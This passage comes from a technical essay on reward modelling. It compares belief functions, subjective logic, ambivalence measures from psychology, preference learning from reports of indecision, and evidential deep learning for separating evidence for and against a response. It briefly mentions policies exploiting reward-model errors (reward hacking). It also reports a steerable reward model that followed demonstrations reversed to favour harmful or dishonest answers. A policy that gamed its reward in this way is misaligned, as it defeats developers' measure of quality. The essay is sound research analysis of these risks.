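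Pearl illustrates the difference between belief and probability with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich Mary made. But his belief that he will win is 0, because while the sandwich is unknown, neither heads nor tails would guarantee a win. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his belief rises to 0.5 whatever her answer, because one of the two coin results would then guarantee a win. Someone who acted on such beliefs might pay to learn what the sandwich is, even though the answer cannot change the odds. A developer who bought expert reviews whenever belief was low could waste money in the same way.

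Shafer answers that the probability Pearl asks for sometimes doesn't exist. We may know how often a kind of witness is reliable but have no sound basis for the probability of the event itself, and in those cases belief functions use what we do know. Shafer also responds to Pearl's principle that if belief would rise to the same level whatever we learned, it should be at that level already. He says this assumes we know the procedure that determines what we might learn.

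Shafer's second answer works better for another of Pearl's examples. One of three prisoners will be executed, and a guard tells the first prisoner the name of another who will go free. Under Dempster's rule, the first prisoner's belief that he will die rises from one third to one half whichever name he hears. But ordinary conditional probability gives the same wrong result if he updates on the named man's release and ignores how the guard chose the name. The guard always avoids naming the man who asked, and this bias violates the conditions of both methods. Pearl's objection stands in Paul's case, which has no such bias. Paul knows that he will hear either "ham" or "turkey", and Shafer concedes that a belief certain to rise in such a situation "seems odd".

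Pearl also argues that simpler tools can combine the evidence equally well. If we want to end up with an ordinary probability, we can replace each source with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is good than if it is bad. A source that justifies a belief of p becomes a ratio of 1/(1 − p). The physician's 0.9 multiplies the odds of "good" by 10, and the pharmacist's 0.7 divides them by 3.33. If the odds started even, they become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Dempster's rule gives the same result when we combine both verdicts with a prior of 0.5.

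The physician contributes 10 decibans (the unit Good used for the loaded die) in favour, and the pharmacist contributes 5.2 against. Shafer's measure of the weight of evidence, −log(1 − p), gives the same numbers. So a Bayesian can also keep support and opposition separate, by recording both weights before subtracting one from the other.

The weights also show that the conflict can still be recovered after applying Dempster's rule. With two outcomes, dividing the belief in each by its plausibility gives the original strengths, as long as some mass remains uncommitted. For "good" this is 0.73/0.81 = 0.9, and for "bad" it is 0.19/0.27 = 0.7. The width of the interval, which people usually look at, does not reveal these strengths. Pearl noted that this width, the gap between plausibility and belief, measures neither the conflict in the evidence nor our ignorance.

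The remaining dispute is partly about the burden of proof. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) attributes to Pearl the implicit view that probability is enough unless someone shows that another method is clearly better. The alternative is to develop several theories in parallel and find out where each works best. For choosing how to build a reward model, Pearl's standard seems more useful, because a richer output takes more effort to build, which its benefits should justify.

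### Subjective logic and the Beta distribution

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, presents the same three masses in a form that is easier to connect with data. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, along with a base rate a. The base rate is the probability we would give the claim with no specific evidence. Dagenais and David give the formula that turns an opinion into a probability:

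P = b + a·u

With no evidence, u is 1 and P equals the base rate. As u shrinks, P approaches b. For the vague answer, with b = 0.2, u = 0.8 and a base rate of 0.5, P is 0.6. If only a tenth of answers to obscure questions were good, a base rate of 0.1 would lower P to 0.28. The base rate affects P a great deal when little is known about an answer, but hardly changes it for the drug-interaction answer, where u is 0.08.

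*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022), which Jøsang co-wrote, uses "vacuity" for uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence and "discord" for disagreement among the alternatives. In an opinion, u measures vacuity, and discord is present when belief and disbelief are both substantial.

Each opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to a Beta distribution, the standard way to describe what we know about an unknown probability. Suppose we have r observations in favour of a claim and s against it. Then

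b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The matching Beta distribution has parameters r + 2a and s + 2(1 − a), and its mean is exactly b + a·u. The 2 is a convention that sets how much the base rate counts. With a base rate of 0.5 and no observations, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With 50 observations on each side, the mean is still 0.5, but u falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation drops from 0.29 to 0.05. (Evidential neural networks, which learn to output such counts, rely on this correspondence.)

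Working backwards, the physician's 0.9 is worth 18 favourable observations and the pharmacist's 0.7 is worth about 4.7 unfavourable ones. If we put all of them together, the formulas return 0.73, 0.19 and 0.08, the same masses as Dempster's rule. The confident "good" is therefore less of an anomaly than it first appears. On this scale 0.9 represents almost four times as much evidence as 0.7, although the two numbers look similar. (The methods do not always agree. Two independent beliefs of 0.9 in favour give 0.95 if we add up the counts and 0.99 under Dempster's rule.)

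This correspondence supports a Bayesian objection to the whole theory. A distribution over probabilities already distinguishes ignorance from an even chance and follows the ordinary laws of probability, so Bayesians see no need for a second calculus. Defenders of belief functions can answer that a Beta distribution describes uncertainty about an underlying probability. That suits repeated events, but we may have no relevant set of cases for one unusual medical answer. Shafer makes this point about frequencies in general, arguing that there may be no good reference class or several competing ones.

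The Bayesian reply is strong for a reward model because developers train it on the judgments of many people, so the unknown probability can be a real frequency, the share of raters who would approve of the answer. But 50 approvals and 50 rejections could come from two camps that each see only one side, or from 100 people who all see the merits and the flaw and find it hard to choose. Both cases give the same Beta distribution. Developers would have to collect evidence on merits and flaws from each rater to tell them apart, whether they then used Bayesian probability or belief functions.

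### From a belief function to a decision

Shafer's 1976 book dealt with judgment and left decisions to others. Smets proposed keeping the uncommitted mass while reasoning and dividing it equally among the possibilities only when it is time to act. The result is the pignistic probability, from the Latin for a wager:

BetP(good) = m(good) + m(either)/2

This is 0.73 + 0.04 = 0.77 for the drug-interaction answer after Dempster's rule, and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 for the vague answer. A policy trained on these numbers would learn to prefer the drug-interaction answer despite its dangerous omission. Keeping the contradictory mass, as Smets does, doesn't change this, because he removes it and rescales the rest before betting.

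Yager's rule gives the drug-interaction answer 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60, the same as the vague one. This is no coincidence. When one source supports "good" and another supports "bad", the pignistic probability under Yager's rule is always

(1 + support − opposition)/2

which is just the net score on a different scale. Averaging also gives a rescaled net score, and both medical answers get 0.55. A developer could thus adopt a belief function, combine the evidence carefully and finish with exactly the information that a single-number reward model would have given.

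The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, replaces the equal split with a weight for optimism, h, between 0 and 1:

value = (1 − h) × Bel(good) + h × Pl(good)

At h = 0.5, this equals the pignistic probability. A cautious developer could set h to 0, which counts only the belief and gives the drug-interaction answer 0.73 and the vague one 0.20. With h at 1, the most optimistic setting, the scores are 0.81 and 1. The vague answer ranks higher once h exceeds about 0.74. A high h could encourage a policy to explore unfamiliar kinds of response, but it would also reward answers just because nobody had examined them.

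A cautious choice of h does little to address the conflict. If the developer accepts any answer valued at 0.7 or more, the drug-interaction answer passes at every level of h, because its whole interval lies above the threshold. The vague answer passes only if h is at least 0.625, so its interval correctly shows that more evidence could change the decision. To catch the drug-interaction answer, the developer needs a rule that uses the conflict itself, such as sending an answer to a pharmacist whenever the contradictory mass exceeds 0.5, before converting the masses into a reward.

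## What human judgments reveal about conflict and indifference

A rule that acts on conflict needs data that records conflict, and reward models get much of their data from people. Psychologists noticed decades ago that someone who marks the middle of a scale from "dislike" to "like" may have no feelings about the subject, or strong feelings both ways. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, whose attitude to suicide might come out as "neutral" or "slightly positive" on such a scale, which would hide his indecision.

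### Separate scales for liking and disliking

Cacioppo and Berntson (1994), in *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, reviewed evidence that a single scale is not enough to describe attitudes. They treat positive and negative evaluation as two processes. A person feels neutral about something that triggers neither process and conflicted about something that strongly triggers both. Often one process rises as the other falls, and they ask when this happens and when it doesn't.

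Indifference and ambivalence tend to look alike in behaviour because both lead to similar middling responses. An animal can't approach a thing and withdraw from it at the same time, so its positive and negative evaluations have to combine into one net response. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, compare this to the muscles of the arm. The brain can tense the biceps and triceps together, but the forearm can only bend or straighten at any moment.

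Some of Cacioppo and colleagues' evidence comes from cases where positive and negative reactions did not move in opposite directions. Rats that tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine alternated between vigorous acceptance and vigorous rejection, whereas a single scale would predict a weak response. Students who scored above average on an exam reported more positive feelings afterwards but no fewer negative ones, and those below average reported more negative feelings but no fewer positive ones. But Cacioppo and colleagues also found that such cases are uncommon. In a standard set of several hundred photographs, the vast majority fitted the usual pattern, in which more liking goes with less disliking. If ratings of chatbot answers follow the same pattern, a second number would be redundant for most answers and useful for a minority.

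To measure ambivalence, researchers usually ask people to rate a thing's good side while ignoring the bad, and then the reverse. One formula for combining the ratings, which *Ambivalence versus Valence* credits to Kaplan (1972), is

ambivalence = (P + N) − |P − N|

where P is the positive rating and N the negative one. This equals twice the smaller rating, the same quantity that Opoku and Banahene divide by total evidence to get conflict. The drug-interaction answer, with support of 0.9 and opposition of 0.7, scores 1.4, and the vague answer scores 0.

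Other formulas respond differently to added support. Suppose a friendlier opening raises the drug-interaction answer's support to 1.2. Kaplan's measure stays at 1.4. A common alternative, which triples the weaker side and subtracts the stronger, falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Another, which multiplies the two sides, rises from 0.63 to 0.84. So even when both numbers are known, psychologists don't agree on whether extra praise makes a judgment more or less conflicted.

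*Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Cavazza, Pillaud and Butera, 2019) distinguishes this calculated or "potential" ambivalence from "felt" ambivalence, which researchers measure by asking people directly. The two are only moderately related. A pharmacist may see both the sound advice and the missing warning without feeling torn, because the answer is obviously unsafe. Asking raters whether they feel conflicted is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to learn about a response's merits and flaws.

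The main objection to the two-scale view is that the questions themselves may make positive and negative feelings look more independent than they are. Positive and negative scales often share their wording and endpoints, so a person who tends to tick high boxes will score high on both. Green and Citrin, as Cacioppo and colleagues recount, showed that this habit can have that effect in survey data on attitudes to Hispanics. A later study by Nelson corrected for it statistically and found that students' feelings about the poor still required two scales, but their feelings about African Americans fitted a single scale. A developer who found conflict in a set of ratings would therefore have to rule out the raters' habit of ticking high boxes as the cause.

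### Why forced comparisons cannot fix the split

Reward models rarely learn from separate ratings. Suppose a developer gives one two outputs, support s and opposition o, and trains it on forced comparisons with s − o as the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([s(A) − o(A)] − [s(B) − o(B)])

Adding some amount c(A) to both of A's numbers and another amount c(B) to both of B's changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss, because each amount cancels within its own bracket. An ordinary reward model leaves one number undetermined for each prompt, the position of zero, and a model with two outputs leaves a further number undetermined for each response.

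More comparison data would not determine the sum of support and opposition. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that what a model learns from the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how often each pair comes up and how often people prefer each member of it. Even with unlimited comparisons, training recovers only those preference rates, or the closest fit to them if no set of scores can produce them exactly.

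Training will still produce some split between support and opposition, for reasons unrelated to the responses. If the two outputs can move freely, each step that raises a response's support lowers its opposition by the same amount, so its total evidence stays at its initial value. If the developer also penalises large outputs, the penalty for a net score of 0.2 is lowest when support is 0.2 and opposition is 0, so the model would no longer represent conflicting evidence for any response.

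Pukdee and colleagues also show that if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. These frequencies don't measure support and opposition, because both also depend on how common the response is in the data. A response that makes up 3% of winners and 1% of losers gets a score of 1.1, and so does one that makes up 0.3% and 0.1%. The first is more common, but it need not have greater merits or worse flaws.

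### Letting people report that they are torn

The split stays hidden because the predicted choice depends only on the net score. Flanigan and Si study what happens when people can also report conflict or indifference. Their two scores concern a pair of options, not the merits and flaws of one. Each priority j has a weight w_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and favours option A by an amount d_j between −1 and 1, which is negative if it favours B. Then

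s+ = the sum of w_j × d_j over the priorities that favour A

s− = the sum of w_j × |d_j| over the priorities that favour B

In their two-threshold test, the person counts as indifferent if the total, s+ + s−, is below t1. Otherwise, the person counts as in conflict if the gap between the two scores is less than t2 times the total.

Suppose a reader weights brevity and completeness equally and compares a brief answer with a thorough one. The brief answer is better on brevity by 0.8, and the thorough one is better on completeness by 0.6, so s+ is 0.4 and s− is 0.3. With both thresholds set at 0.25, the reader is in conflict, because the total of 0.7 is well above the first threshold and the gap of 0.1 is less than a quarter of the total. If the answers differed by only 0.1 in brevity and 0.08 in completeness, the total would be 0.09, which is below the first threshold, and the reader would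 be indifferent.

People don't always report their state accurately, so the model adds noise. Once the total passes t1,

P(reports preferring A) = sigmoid(β × [(s+ − s−) − t2 × (s+ + s−)])

The formula for B swaps the two scores, and the remaining probability goes to "conflict". A larger β means less noise. With β at 10, the value Flanigan and Si use, the reader in the example prefers the brief answer 32% of the time, prefers the thorough one 6% of the time, and reports conflict 62% of the time.

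With nonzero thresholds, the reader's judgments depend on the total of the two scores as well as the gap between them. Suppose the differences between the answers grow to 1.0 and 0.8, which raises both scores by 0.1 and leaves the gap unchanged. If both thresholds were zero, the reader would still choose the brief answer 73% of the time. With the thresholds at 0.25, reports of conflict rise from 62% to 74%. A researcher who trusted the model could therefore infer both scores from how often the reader gives each judgment.

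Flanigan and Si prove that in the Bradley-Terry special case, both thresholds are zero and every priority is separable, meaning that a person can apply it to one decision without knowing the others. A wish for equal shares is not separable. Someone who cares mostly about equality and slightly about family might have to allocate two goods between a relative and a stranger. When asked about one good, they can't tell what equality requires without knowing who gets the other. Their slight preference for family therefore decides both comparisons, and the learner infers that the relative should get both goods. Flanigan and Si show that in such cases no learning method can recover the weight on equality from forced comparisons. Someone who wanted a chatbot to recommend a fair spread of charities over many conversations would have the same difficulty judging a single recommendation.

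### How often people seem torn

For evidence that people experience indecision, Flanigan and Si went back to 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation. Each participant had talked through three choices between patients. One had to choose between a patient with one dependant who would live 10 more years and a patient with no dependants who would live 20 more years. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

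The researchers coded each choice, by hand and with a language model, for five signs of indecision: statements that the choice was hard, self-correction, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. Only 8 participants showed signs on two or more of their three choices, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 choices showed at least one sign.

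About half of the choices is still a lot, but the coding was generous because it counted phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they have made up their minds. It also doesn't separate conflict from indifference or a lack of information. Choosing who gets a kidney is far more fraught than choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis, so the rate among raters of chatbot answers could be much lower, though medical or political questions might come closer to the kidney rate.

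### What reports of indecision add to learning

The rest of their evidence comes from simulations. A simulated person chooses among candidates with five features and gives each feature a weight. The learner is given the features and estimates these weights, choosing at every step the question predicted to be most informative. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights.

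The simulations began with forced choices and thresholds of 0.25. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model, but the simulated person didn't follow it when indecisive. The table gives the resulting loss as a share of what was at stake, first on average, then for the worst possible decision.

| What an indecisive person does when forced to choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
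| Follows the most important priority that favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing a choice did little harm on average, because the learned weights still pointed in roughly the right direction. For a reward model, the worst-case figures matter more than the average, because a policy trained against it can exploit its errors (reward hacking).

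Another experiment measured how fast the learner improved when the person could report indecision. The comparison with forced choices was demanding because the forced choices here followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no coin-flipping or favouritism. These are the results with both thresholds at 0.4, where the largest possible error in the weights is 2.

| What the learner used | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
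|---|---|---|
| Choices and reports of conflict or indifference | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Choices only, with indecisive answers thrown away | 0.34 | 1.8% |

Discarding indecisive answers was worse than forcing a choice. This counts against the approach of Christiano and colleagues, who left incomparable clips out of their database. Learning the thresholds along with the weights made almost no difference to the speed. Forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that the person was indecisive about nearly everything.

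Indecision helps because it bounds the weights from both sides. Suppose our reader gives an unknown weight w to brevity and the rest to completeness. If the reader firmly prefers the brief answer, w could be anything from 0.56 to 1. If the reader reports conflict, w is between 0.31 and 0.56.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a parallel result about uncertainty over facts. An emergency doctor who wants to minimise harm treats a patient for a heart attack when its probability exceeds some cut-off, which reflects how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against needless treatment. If every case is certain, any cut-off between 0 and 1 would lead to the same decisions, so an observer learns nothing about the doctor's own cut-off. Decisions about patients near the cut-off reveal it, and the more common such patients are, the fewer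 decisions the observer needs to see.

These results support collecting richer labels more than they support adding a second output. The learner did almost as well when the person could report only indecision, without saying whether it came from conflict or indifference. The losses in both tables are also measured against the weighted sum of the priorities, which is a single score. A developer could collect reports of indecision, use them to train an ordinary reward model, and get the full benefit seen in the simulations.

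They also reveal a gap in the argument about forced comparisons. The learner had the features in advance and needed only their weights, which forced choices can identify. With the weights, it can add up the two sides of any pair. A reward model built on a fixed list of qualities could do the same, but it would still miss conflict within a single quality.

Learning may also be slower in practice than in the simulations. Flanigan and Si note that real people might report indecision to save effort, whereas the simulated people reported it honestly apart from random noise. They also expect smaller gains when the learner can't choose its questions, as is usual for a developer with a fixed set of comparisons.

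### Labels that could show both sides

A developer who wants to learn support and opposition has several kinds of label to choose from.

| Label | What it separates | What it still mixes up | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Close pairs from clear ones | Two good answers, two bad ones, a torn rater and a baffled one | One more button, which raters may press to save effort |
| "Both bad" | Pairs of poor answers from pairs of good ones | A good answer with one fatal flaw and an answer that is bad throughout | One more button, and an agreed standard for "bad" |
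| Repeated votes on a pair | Agreement from division | Two opposed camps and a crowd of torn individuals | Fewer pairs for the same money |
| Stated confidence | Disputes between sure raters from disputes between unsure ones | A rater who sees strong points on both sides and one who sees none | One more question, and checks that confidence tracks accuracy |
| Separate ratings of merits and flaws | Conflict within one answer from a lack of strong points either way | A bland answer and one that nobody could assess | Two ratings for each answer, and corrections for rating habits |

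People do use a way out when they have one. Flanigan and Si cite a kidney-allocation experiment from 2021 in which participants frequently chose an explicit "indecision" option. They also cite work on reward learning from 2024 which found, as they did, that ignoring ties makes learning worse. But ties won't necessarily reveal the split. In a classic extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a response wins only if its score leads by some margin t:

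P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − t)

With t at 1, two responses with equal scores tie 46% of the time. The chance of a tie still depends only on the gap between net scores, so adding equal amounts to a response's support and opposition doesn't change it. Flanigan and Si's model can recover the total only because it assumes that people need a bigger gap when there is more at stake on both sides. That is plausible, but a developer should test whether, for the same net gap, raters declare more ties when the reasons on both sides are strong than when they are weak.

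A "both bad" vote can supply the fixed zero that comparisons lack. If raters cast it whenever both answers fall below an acceptable standard, that standard becomes a reference point for the scores. For example, if two answers both omit the drug warning but one is better written, a forced comparison records only that one is better, while a "both bad" vote records that neither is acceptable. The vote would also provide some information about opposition in particular if the instructions told raters to cast it whenever each answer contains a serious error, whatever its merits.

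Repeated votes on the same pair give a better estimate of how divided people are, and some reward models learn such divisions directly. However, collecting repeated votes means covering fewer pairs. The same 10,000 votes can cover 10,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs ten times. Even ten votes give an imprecise estimate. If raters are evenly split, the observed share has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a result of seven to three could easily be chance. Asking the same rater again on another day might reveal personal indecision, since someone who is torn may change their answer, but raters may also change their answers out of carelessness.

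### Using stated confidence

Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, developed a way to turn each rater's label into a subjective-logic opinion that reflects how sure the rater was and how reliable they usually are. A rater who says "good" with 0.9 confidence contributes a belief of 0.9 in "good" and an uncertainty of 0.1. If the rater's reliability is 0.8, the belief shrinks to 0.72 and the uncertainty grows to 0.28. The method then merges the opinions into a training target, using a rule that reduces uncertainty as evidence accumulates.

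Suppose two fully reliable raters disagree about an answer, each with a confidence of 0.9. The merged opinion assigns 0.47 to good, 0.47 to bad and 0.05 to uncertainty. If each rater's confidence were only 0.2, the values would be 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67. A majority vote would be tied in both cases, but the encoding distinguishes confident disagreement from disagreement between raters who are mostly guessing.

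The method works less well when the conflict is within one person. A rater usually picks one label, and the method assigns all of that rater's belief to it. A rater who sees both the sound advice and the missing warning might choose "good" with a confidence of 0.2, and so might a rater who knows nothing about the drug. To record the difference, the developer would have to let raters divide their judgment between "good" and "bad" and separately state how confident they are in that division.

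Vasilakes and colleagues tested the encodings on artificial data with five classes and ten simulated raters, whose confidence and reliability they varied. The encodings recovered the true labels' probabilities better than majority voting or simple averaging. But the researchers built these data so that low confidence meant a less definite label, whereas real raters can be confident and wrong. They knew of no real dataset that records confidence, reliability and disagreement together. They report that their method matched existing ones on real language and image data.

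### Rating merits and flaws separately

Separate ratings are the only label in the table that records support and opposition directly, and they apply to a single response. A rater would score the drug-interaction answer's good points while ignoring its faults, then do the reverse. Adding a "can't assess" option would help distinguish a bland answer from one the rater doesn't know enough to judge.

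Green and Citrin's objection applies here. Suppose a rater habitually marks both support and opposition 0.2 too high. A clearly good answer, with support of 0.9 and opposition of 0.1, then gets 1.1 and 0.3. The net score is still 0.8, but Kaplan's measure of ambivalence triples from 0.2 to 0.6. Forced comparisons can't detect this error because it adds the same amount to both sides.

Developers could therefore use comparisons to check only part of the result. Something is wrong with the ratings if merits minus flaws fails to predict which response people choose, but the totals may be inflated even when the prediction is right. To check the totals, a developer could include answers with planted errors and ask raters to mark the sentence that contains each flaw. A rater who gives a high flaw score to an answer without flaws would then have no sentence to mark.

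## Evidential deep learning: can a network learn how much evidence it has?

Even careful ratings of merits and flaws cover only the rated responses, but the policy keeps writing new ones. A reward model with two outputs has to estimate the evidence for and against each new response from the text alone. Evidential deep learning is a way to train a neural network to estimate evidence from its input. Standard image classifiers tend to make confident predictions even on inputs unlike their training data, and Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) developed the method for this problem in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. When they gradually rotated a picture of the digit 1, a standard network classified it as a 2 and then as a 5, with high confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

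### Turning outputs into evidence

An ordinary classifier ends with a function called softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues replaced it with a function that sets negative outputs to zero, and treated each result as the amount of evidence e for one class. With K classes, the other quantities follow:

α_k = e_k + 1, and S = the sum of all the α_k

belief b_k = e_k / S, vacuity u = K / S, probability p_k = α_k / S

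The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For two classes, the formulas are the same as in subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5, except that a network supplies the counts.

Vacuity distinguishes evidence of (9, 9) from evidence of (0, 0), although both give a probability of 0.5. But it is the same for (9, 9) as for (18, 0), so it doesn't show whether the evidence conflicts. Researchers measure conflict with a separate quantity, dissonance. The general formula, which Guo and colleagues give, compares the classes two at a time. A pair's balance is 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k), which is 1 if the two beliefs are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. Each class's belief is multiplied by its average balance with the other classes, weighted by their beliefs, and dissonance is the sum of these products. With two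 classes it reduces to

dissonance = 2 × min(b_good, b_bad)

| Evidence (good, bad) | Probability of "good" | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (9, 9) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| (18, 0) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (18, 4.7), the drug-interaction answer | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0), the vague answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |

(With no evidence at all the balance is undefined, and *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) sets dissonance to zero.)

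Dissonance equals Opoku and Banahene's measure of conflict multiplied by 1 − u. This corrects a weakness of their measure, which is 1 even when each side has only 0.01 of evidence. Dissonance in that case is only 0.01. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) also distinguishes vacuity from dissonance, for texts labelled positive or negative. High vacuity means a text is unfamiliar, and high dissonance means it is familiar but inconclusive.

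The notation can therefore describe all four states a developer might want to tell apart. Training determines whether the numbers measure what their names suggest.

### How training can turn conflict into ignorance

Nobody labels the amount of evidence. Each training example comes only with its correct class, and the network has to find evidence values that give a low loss. Sensoy and colleagues chose

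loss = the sum over classes of (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The squared term measures the prediction error, and the other term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found that these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

In their example, a network learns that a large circle is evidence for the digit 0, but some sixes contain the same circle. If sixes are rare in the data, weakening the link would raise the loss on the zeros more than it would lower the loss on the sixes, so the misleading evidence remains. To reduce it, they added a regulariser, a penalty that grows with the evidence for the wrong classes. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for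 any example that the network cannot classify correctly.

This design works poorly when the evidence conflicts. Suppose raters call a certain kind of answer good half the time and bad half the time. If the network outputs (9, 9), the loss is 0.52, and at full weight the regulariser adds 1.40 whichever label comes up, because the nine units on the other side count as misleading. If the network outputs (0, 0), the loss is 0.67 and the regulariser adds nothing. The average total of loss and regulariser is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence on each side, where vacuity is 0.89. So even after training on a million evenly split verdicts, the network would output almost no evidence about the answer.

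*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends the method's high uncertainty in "low-evidence or boundary regions" as an intentional choice that keeps predictions cautious away from the training data. That makes sense if a classifier only has to abstain when uncertainty is high. But a developer choosing between repairing an answer and researching it needs to know whether the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence or, as in boundary regions, from classes that are hard to separate.

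The early experiments didn't test this, because they only tested how the network handled ignorance. Sensoy and colleagues' network recognised 99.3% of handwritten digits, about the same as its rivals, and was much less confident than they were when shown letters. It also did well when trained on five categories of photograph and tested on five others.

Later researchers changed the regulariser in various ways. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) calls such penalties heuristic. Its regulariser encourages evidence for the correct class so that training examples don't get stuck at zero evidence.

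### A Beta distribution over preferences

The closest application to rewards so far is a model that Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) describe in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Before scoring a response, it reads some example comparisons, or demonstrations, which let a developer change its standards without retraining it. It has two outputs for each response, called utility and confidence. For a pair of responses, the model combines them as follows:

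μ = sigmoid(utility(A) − utility(B))

τ = softplus(confidence(A)) + softplus(confidence(B)) + 1

Softplus, log(1 + e^x), makes any number positive. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution over the probability that a rater prefers A, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. Its mean, μ, is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and τ controls how tightly the distribution is concentrated around that mean. When μ is 0.5, a τ of 2 gives the flat distribution for evidence of (0, 0), and a τ of 20 gives the distribution for (9, 9).

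If the rater preferred A, the loss is

loss = −[ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ)] + (λ/N) × KL(the model's Beta, flat Beta)

Here ψ is the digamma function, and the bracket is the average log-probability of the rater's choice under the Beta distribution. The second term penalises departures from the flat distribution, and this penalty weakens as the number of demonstrations, N, grows.

Hong and colleagues trained small open models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on Skywork-Preferences, a public set of comparisons, with 1 to 16 demonstrations per example. The table gives the models' accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, safety, code and mathematics. GRM is a reward model with extra regularisation of its internal activity.

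| Reward model | No demonstrations | 1 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model | not reported | 60.5% | 67.6% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 70.2% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| GRM | 68.2% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 64.9% |

With 64 demonstrations, the Beta model scored only 0.6 points higher than an ordinary reward model with none. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.0 across the Beta model's four runs. A plain Qwen3-4B model prompted to act as a judge also scored 70.3%.

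Its main advantage is that it adapts to the standard in the demonstrations. When the researchers reversed the labels so that the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time. They also reversed only some of the demonstrations and measured how often the model's choices on moral dilemmas reversed. With 64 demonstrations, the share of reversed choices differed from the share of reversed demonstrations by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

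The penalty, rather than the second output, may explain this. In a related test with 32 demonstrations, the average gap was 26 points for a Bradley-Terry model trained with demonstrations and 25 points for the Beta model without its penalty. Adding a constant penalty cut the Beta model's gap to 14 points, and the λ/N version cut it to 10. The penalty also discourages extreme values of μ, so a similar penalty in a model with one output might reduce the gap as much. Hong and colleagues did not include that comparison.

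### Whether confidence is support and opposition

For a pair of responses, A and B, the two Beta parameters can represent support and opposition. Both parameters equal 1 in the flat starting distribution, so subtracting 1 from each leaves the evidence for preferring A and the evidence for preferring B.

For a single response, utility and confidence can't separate the evidence for it from the evidence against it. Utility works like a net score, and confidence doesn't show whether the evidence favors the response. The drug-interaction answer and a bland answer with no serious flaw might both get middling utility and high confidence. The loss also depends only on the sum of the two softplus terms, so if each prompt has one pair of responses, as is typical, the labels don't determine how much of the confidence belongs to each response.

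Hong and colleagues turned the outputs into a reward for single responses by multiplying softplus(confidence) by utility, a formula they call a heuristic. They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 51.4% after training with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% after training with a program that checked the answers. They didn't train a model with utility alone as the reward, so the result doesn't show that confidence helped.

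The multiplication also makes the ranking depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which the training leaves arbitrary. Suppose one response has a utility of 1 and a confidence weight of 2, and another has a utility of 1.5 and a weight of 1. Their rewards are 2 and 1.5, so the first ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from every utility doesn't change the training loss, but it changes the rewards to −4 and −1.5 and reverses the ranking.

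### Does the evidence grow with the data?

From 2022 to 2024, several papers argued that the loss, rather than the data, determines how much evidence these networks output. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, reduced the problem to tossing a coin. A learner sees heads or tails but never the coin's true probability, so nothing in the data directly shows how uncertain it should be. Without a regulariser, the loss is lowest when the learner's output expresses complete certainty about that probability, whether it has seen ten tosses or 100,000.

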